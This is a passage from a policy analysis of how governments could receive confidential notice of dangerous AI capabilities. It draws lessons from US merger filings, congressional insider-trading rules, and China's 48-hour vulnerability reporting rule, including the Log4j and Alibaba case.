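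The way the merger threshold adjusts would be harder to copy for AI. The threshold is tied to the size of the national economy, so it rose by about 6% in 2025. This keeps inflation and growth from gradually bringing in smaller deals, without a new law or a long rule-making process. AI has no similarly accepted measure to tie a threshold to, and its abilities change much faster than the economy does.

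### Officials with market-sensitive secrets

The merger law exempts companies' filings from public-records requests and forbids officials from publishing them, except as needed in legal proceedings. Companies can therefore submit frank internal documents without showing them to competitors. Officials may still give the filings to Congress.

The success of this secrecy is only partly relevant to AI. Listed companies usually announce a merger when they sign it, so investors often know about the deal before officials receive the filing. The more valuable secret is what officials think of the deal, and the agencies say little about that even afterwards. Akin Gump (2026), a law firm, found that formal statements covered only a fraction of the known in-depth investigations that closed in 2025. This reticence protects companies' information but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether officials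 are treating them fairly.

An early report of an AI capability would be a bigger secret, because investors would not yet know that the model existed. Trading by officials became a more pressing concern when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, because officials who receive a confidential briefing from the company can now buy them the same day.

In the United States, the STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that insider-trading law applies to members of Congress, their staff and executive officials, and prohibits them from using confidential information from their jobs for private profit. Members and senior officials must disclose most share trades above $1,000 within 45 days. A separate criminal law bars executive officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, but it does not cover the president, the vice president or members of Congress.

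These rules suit mergers better than AI. A merger filing names the companies involved, so an ethics officer can check whether anyone assigned to the case owns shares in them. News of a model that finds software flaws could affect the lab, its rivals, security firms, banks and the makers of vulnerable software, which are too many companies to cover with a short list of forbidden shares.

The official might also bet on a rise or a fall. A powerful model could bring a lab more customers or lead the government to restrict it, as happened with Fable 5 three days after its release. If Anthropic had been listed then, advance knowledge of the Commerce Department's letter might have been worth more to a trader than anything in the company's test results.

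Advance knowledge of a government decision may also be harder to protect. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates were not "property" under the fraud laws that prosecutors had used. A lab's test results are commercial secrets and probably count as property, but a government plan to restrict the lab's model might not. Prosecutors could still bring an ordinary insider-trading case, but they would have to show that the official broke a duty and that the information mattered to investors. Showing that it mattered could be difficult if the official had seen only an early, ambiguous score.

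The 45-day limit is too long to deter much. In the earlier example of the AI Incident Reporting Act, congressional leaders learn of a hacking ability on 7 April and the lab announces its model on 17 May. A member who bought shares on the day of the notice might not have to disclose the purchase until 22 May. Directors and senior executives of listed companies generally have two business days to report their own trades. Congress could set the same limit for anyone who receives AI notices, or bar those people from owning individual technology shares.

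A log of who read each report, and when, would also help. It would cost little, and investigators could compare it with trading records. It would not reveal whether an official had tipped off a friend, but it would show who had known enough to do so.

### China's 48-hour rule

China's 2021 rule is a much harsher form of notice. Before it, reporting flaws to the government was voluntary. Companies doing business in China must now report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the ministry and the product's owner, and they may not publish code that shows how to exploit it. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* describes the 48-hour deadline as still in force.

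Accounts differ on whether the rule requires companies to report flaws in other companies' software. Cary and Del Rosso think companies must report flaws in products they use as well as in their own. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw* cites a newspaper's interpretation that the rule only "encourages" such reports.

The ministry shares the flaw reports it receives with the police ministry and a national emergency response centre. The centre runs a database whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage. Another partner, Beijing Topsec, is a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem. A flaw that a company reports to an industrial regulator may therefore reach state hackers soon afterwards.

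The rule was tested within three months. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba found a severe weakness in Log4j, a free component of thousands of programs, and privately told the volunteers who maintained it. Telling the maintainers privately was normal good practice among security researchers.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | The engineer reports the flaw to Log4j's maintainers |
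| 26 November | The 48 hours end, if the rule applied |
| 9 December | The flaw becomes public |
| 10 December | The maintainers release a fix |
| 13 December | Alibaba tells the ministry |

The ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The legal basis is unclear. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) notes that the ministry may have relied on the partnership contract instead of the new rule. Either way, the ministry apparently punished Alibaba, which had followed good practice, for not telling the government soon enough. Chinese officials would not tell American investigators whether they had punished Alibaba, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence China knew of Log4j*.

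The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official American inquiry, found no evidence that Chinese state hackers had used the flaw before it became public. One company had seen activity from 1 December, but thought it looked like someone testing the engineer's sample code. This finding does little to show that the rule doesn't help state hackers, because the ministry heard about the flaw only after the public did. If Alibaba had met the 48-hour deadline, officials would have known of a way into systems around the world 13 days before the public did.

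### Have Chinese state hackers gained?

In 2022, Microsoft said that Chinese groups were using more zero-day flaws and that this "likely" reflected the rule's first full year, SecurityWeek reported. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* counted 12 zero-days used by China in 2023, five in 2024 and ten in 2025 by the time of writing. It suggested that the lower numbers might mean China was stockpiling flaws for a crisis.

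Microsoft took a rise in China's numbers as evidence that China was exploiting the reports, while Recorded Future thought a fall might also be evidence of this. If both results fit the theory, the counts are not a good test of it. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a worldwide total of 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so China's numbers may partly reflect a wider pattern. Investigators also cannot trace every attack to a country.

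The published lists of flaws are more informative. One Chinese database used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, but it published only ten in 2022. Some delay was expected because the rule discourages publication before a patch exists. But Cary and Del Rosso argue that if the ministry had been telling manufacturers about the flaws, the manufacturers would have patched them and the flaws would then have been published. A foreign manufacturer told them that it reported flaws in its own products to the ministry, received no reports in return and saw far fewer reports from Chinese researchers. This is one unnamed company's account, but it is consistent with the drop in published flaws.

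Scott and colleagues studied a wider range of products and found that Chinese regulation had a smaller and less consistent effect on the supply of flaw reports than they expected. They measured how many flaws reached software makers, not how many reached hackers, so their count could include flaws that a ministry had already passed to spies.

Chinese spies also had other sources of software flaws. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) found evidence that the Ministry of State Security was probably checking serious flaws for their usefulness in attacks before its public database listed them. According to *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), China began trying to channel such flaws to its military and intelligence services in 2016. By 2023 the ministry had 151 partner companies. Their membership terms required them to supply a combined total of at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical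 ones.

State hackers have probably gained something from the 2021 rule, because they have easy access to the reports and their government had apparently exploited such information before. It is much harder to say how much the rule added to what they already had.

Microsoft runs a programme that gives security firms around the world early details of flaws so that they can prepare defences before a patch comes out. Microsoft says Chinese state groups were trying to exploit flaws in its SharePoint software as early as 7 July 2025. A researcher quoted in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* suspected a leak from the programme, since partners get their first notice two weeks before a patch. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that, although nobody has publicly proved a leak, Microsoft limited early notice for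 firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government.

### When the recipient can use the secret

A report of a software flaw tells a skilled hacker where to attack. A report that a model can find flaws is less dangerous, because it does not give a spy a way into any particular network. The danger is greater when officials also receive the flaws the model has found or, as American testers often do, the model itself.

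The NSA had a similar conflict of interest over cryptography, when businesses wanted unbreakable codes and the agency wanted to read foreign messages. American officials now use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The process generally favours disclosure, according to Recorded Future. This differs from China's approach, but the process may not be able to handle the number of flaws found with AI. A committee can debate a few flaws carefully, but Mythos Preview and its users found thousands within months.

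A single flaw also loses value quickly. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate that makers took an average of nine days to patch a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. At that rate, a government that received every report within 48 hours would have about a week to use each flaw before it was patched. A model can keep finding new flaws after makers have patched the old ones, so an agency has more reason to want lasting access to the model than to want any single report.

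Cary and Del Rosso think the United States should not copy China's rule, even for defence. They argue that the US government lacks the authority and ability to defend private networks, and could do little about a flaw in so short a time. They accept that a shared database might help security firms detect attacks before a patch exists, but say it would also attract foreign spies. This argument is weaker for AI capabilities, because officials who learn that a model is good at hacking may have weeks or months to prepare, and can warn hospitals and banks without knowing about any particular flaw.

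Labs and governments could reduce the risk by handling two kinds of information separately. Labs would promptly tell officials that a model had a dangerous ability, but would send details of each flaw first to the company that could fix it, as Anthropic did with many of Mythos Preview's discoveries. Intelligence agencies would object that they sometimes need the details to recognise an attack already under way. A law could let them use the details for that purpose but forbid offensive use, and congressional committees could check the access records.

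Even if the agency that first receives a report is harmless, it may pass the report to others that are a concern. China's rule sends reports to an industrial ministry, and the worry is about the organisations that receive them next. Moran's incident-reporting bill would similarly send AI reports to the Commerce Department and allow it to share them with intelligence agencies.

Labs that give outside companies early access face a related problem. Apple and Microsoft, which had early access to Mythos Preview, both do business in China. If Cary and Del Rosso are right about the scope of the Chinese rule, these companies may have had to report flaws in their own products to the ministry within 48 hours of finding them. It is not publicly known whether they did. A lab could ask its partners about reporting duties before giving them access, much as Microsoft now considers where its security partners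 are based.
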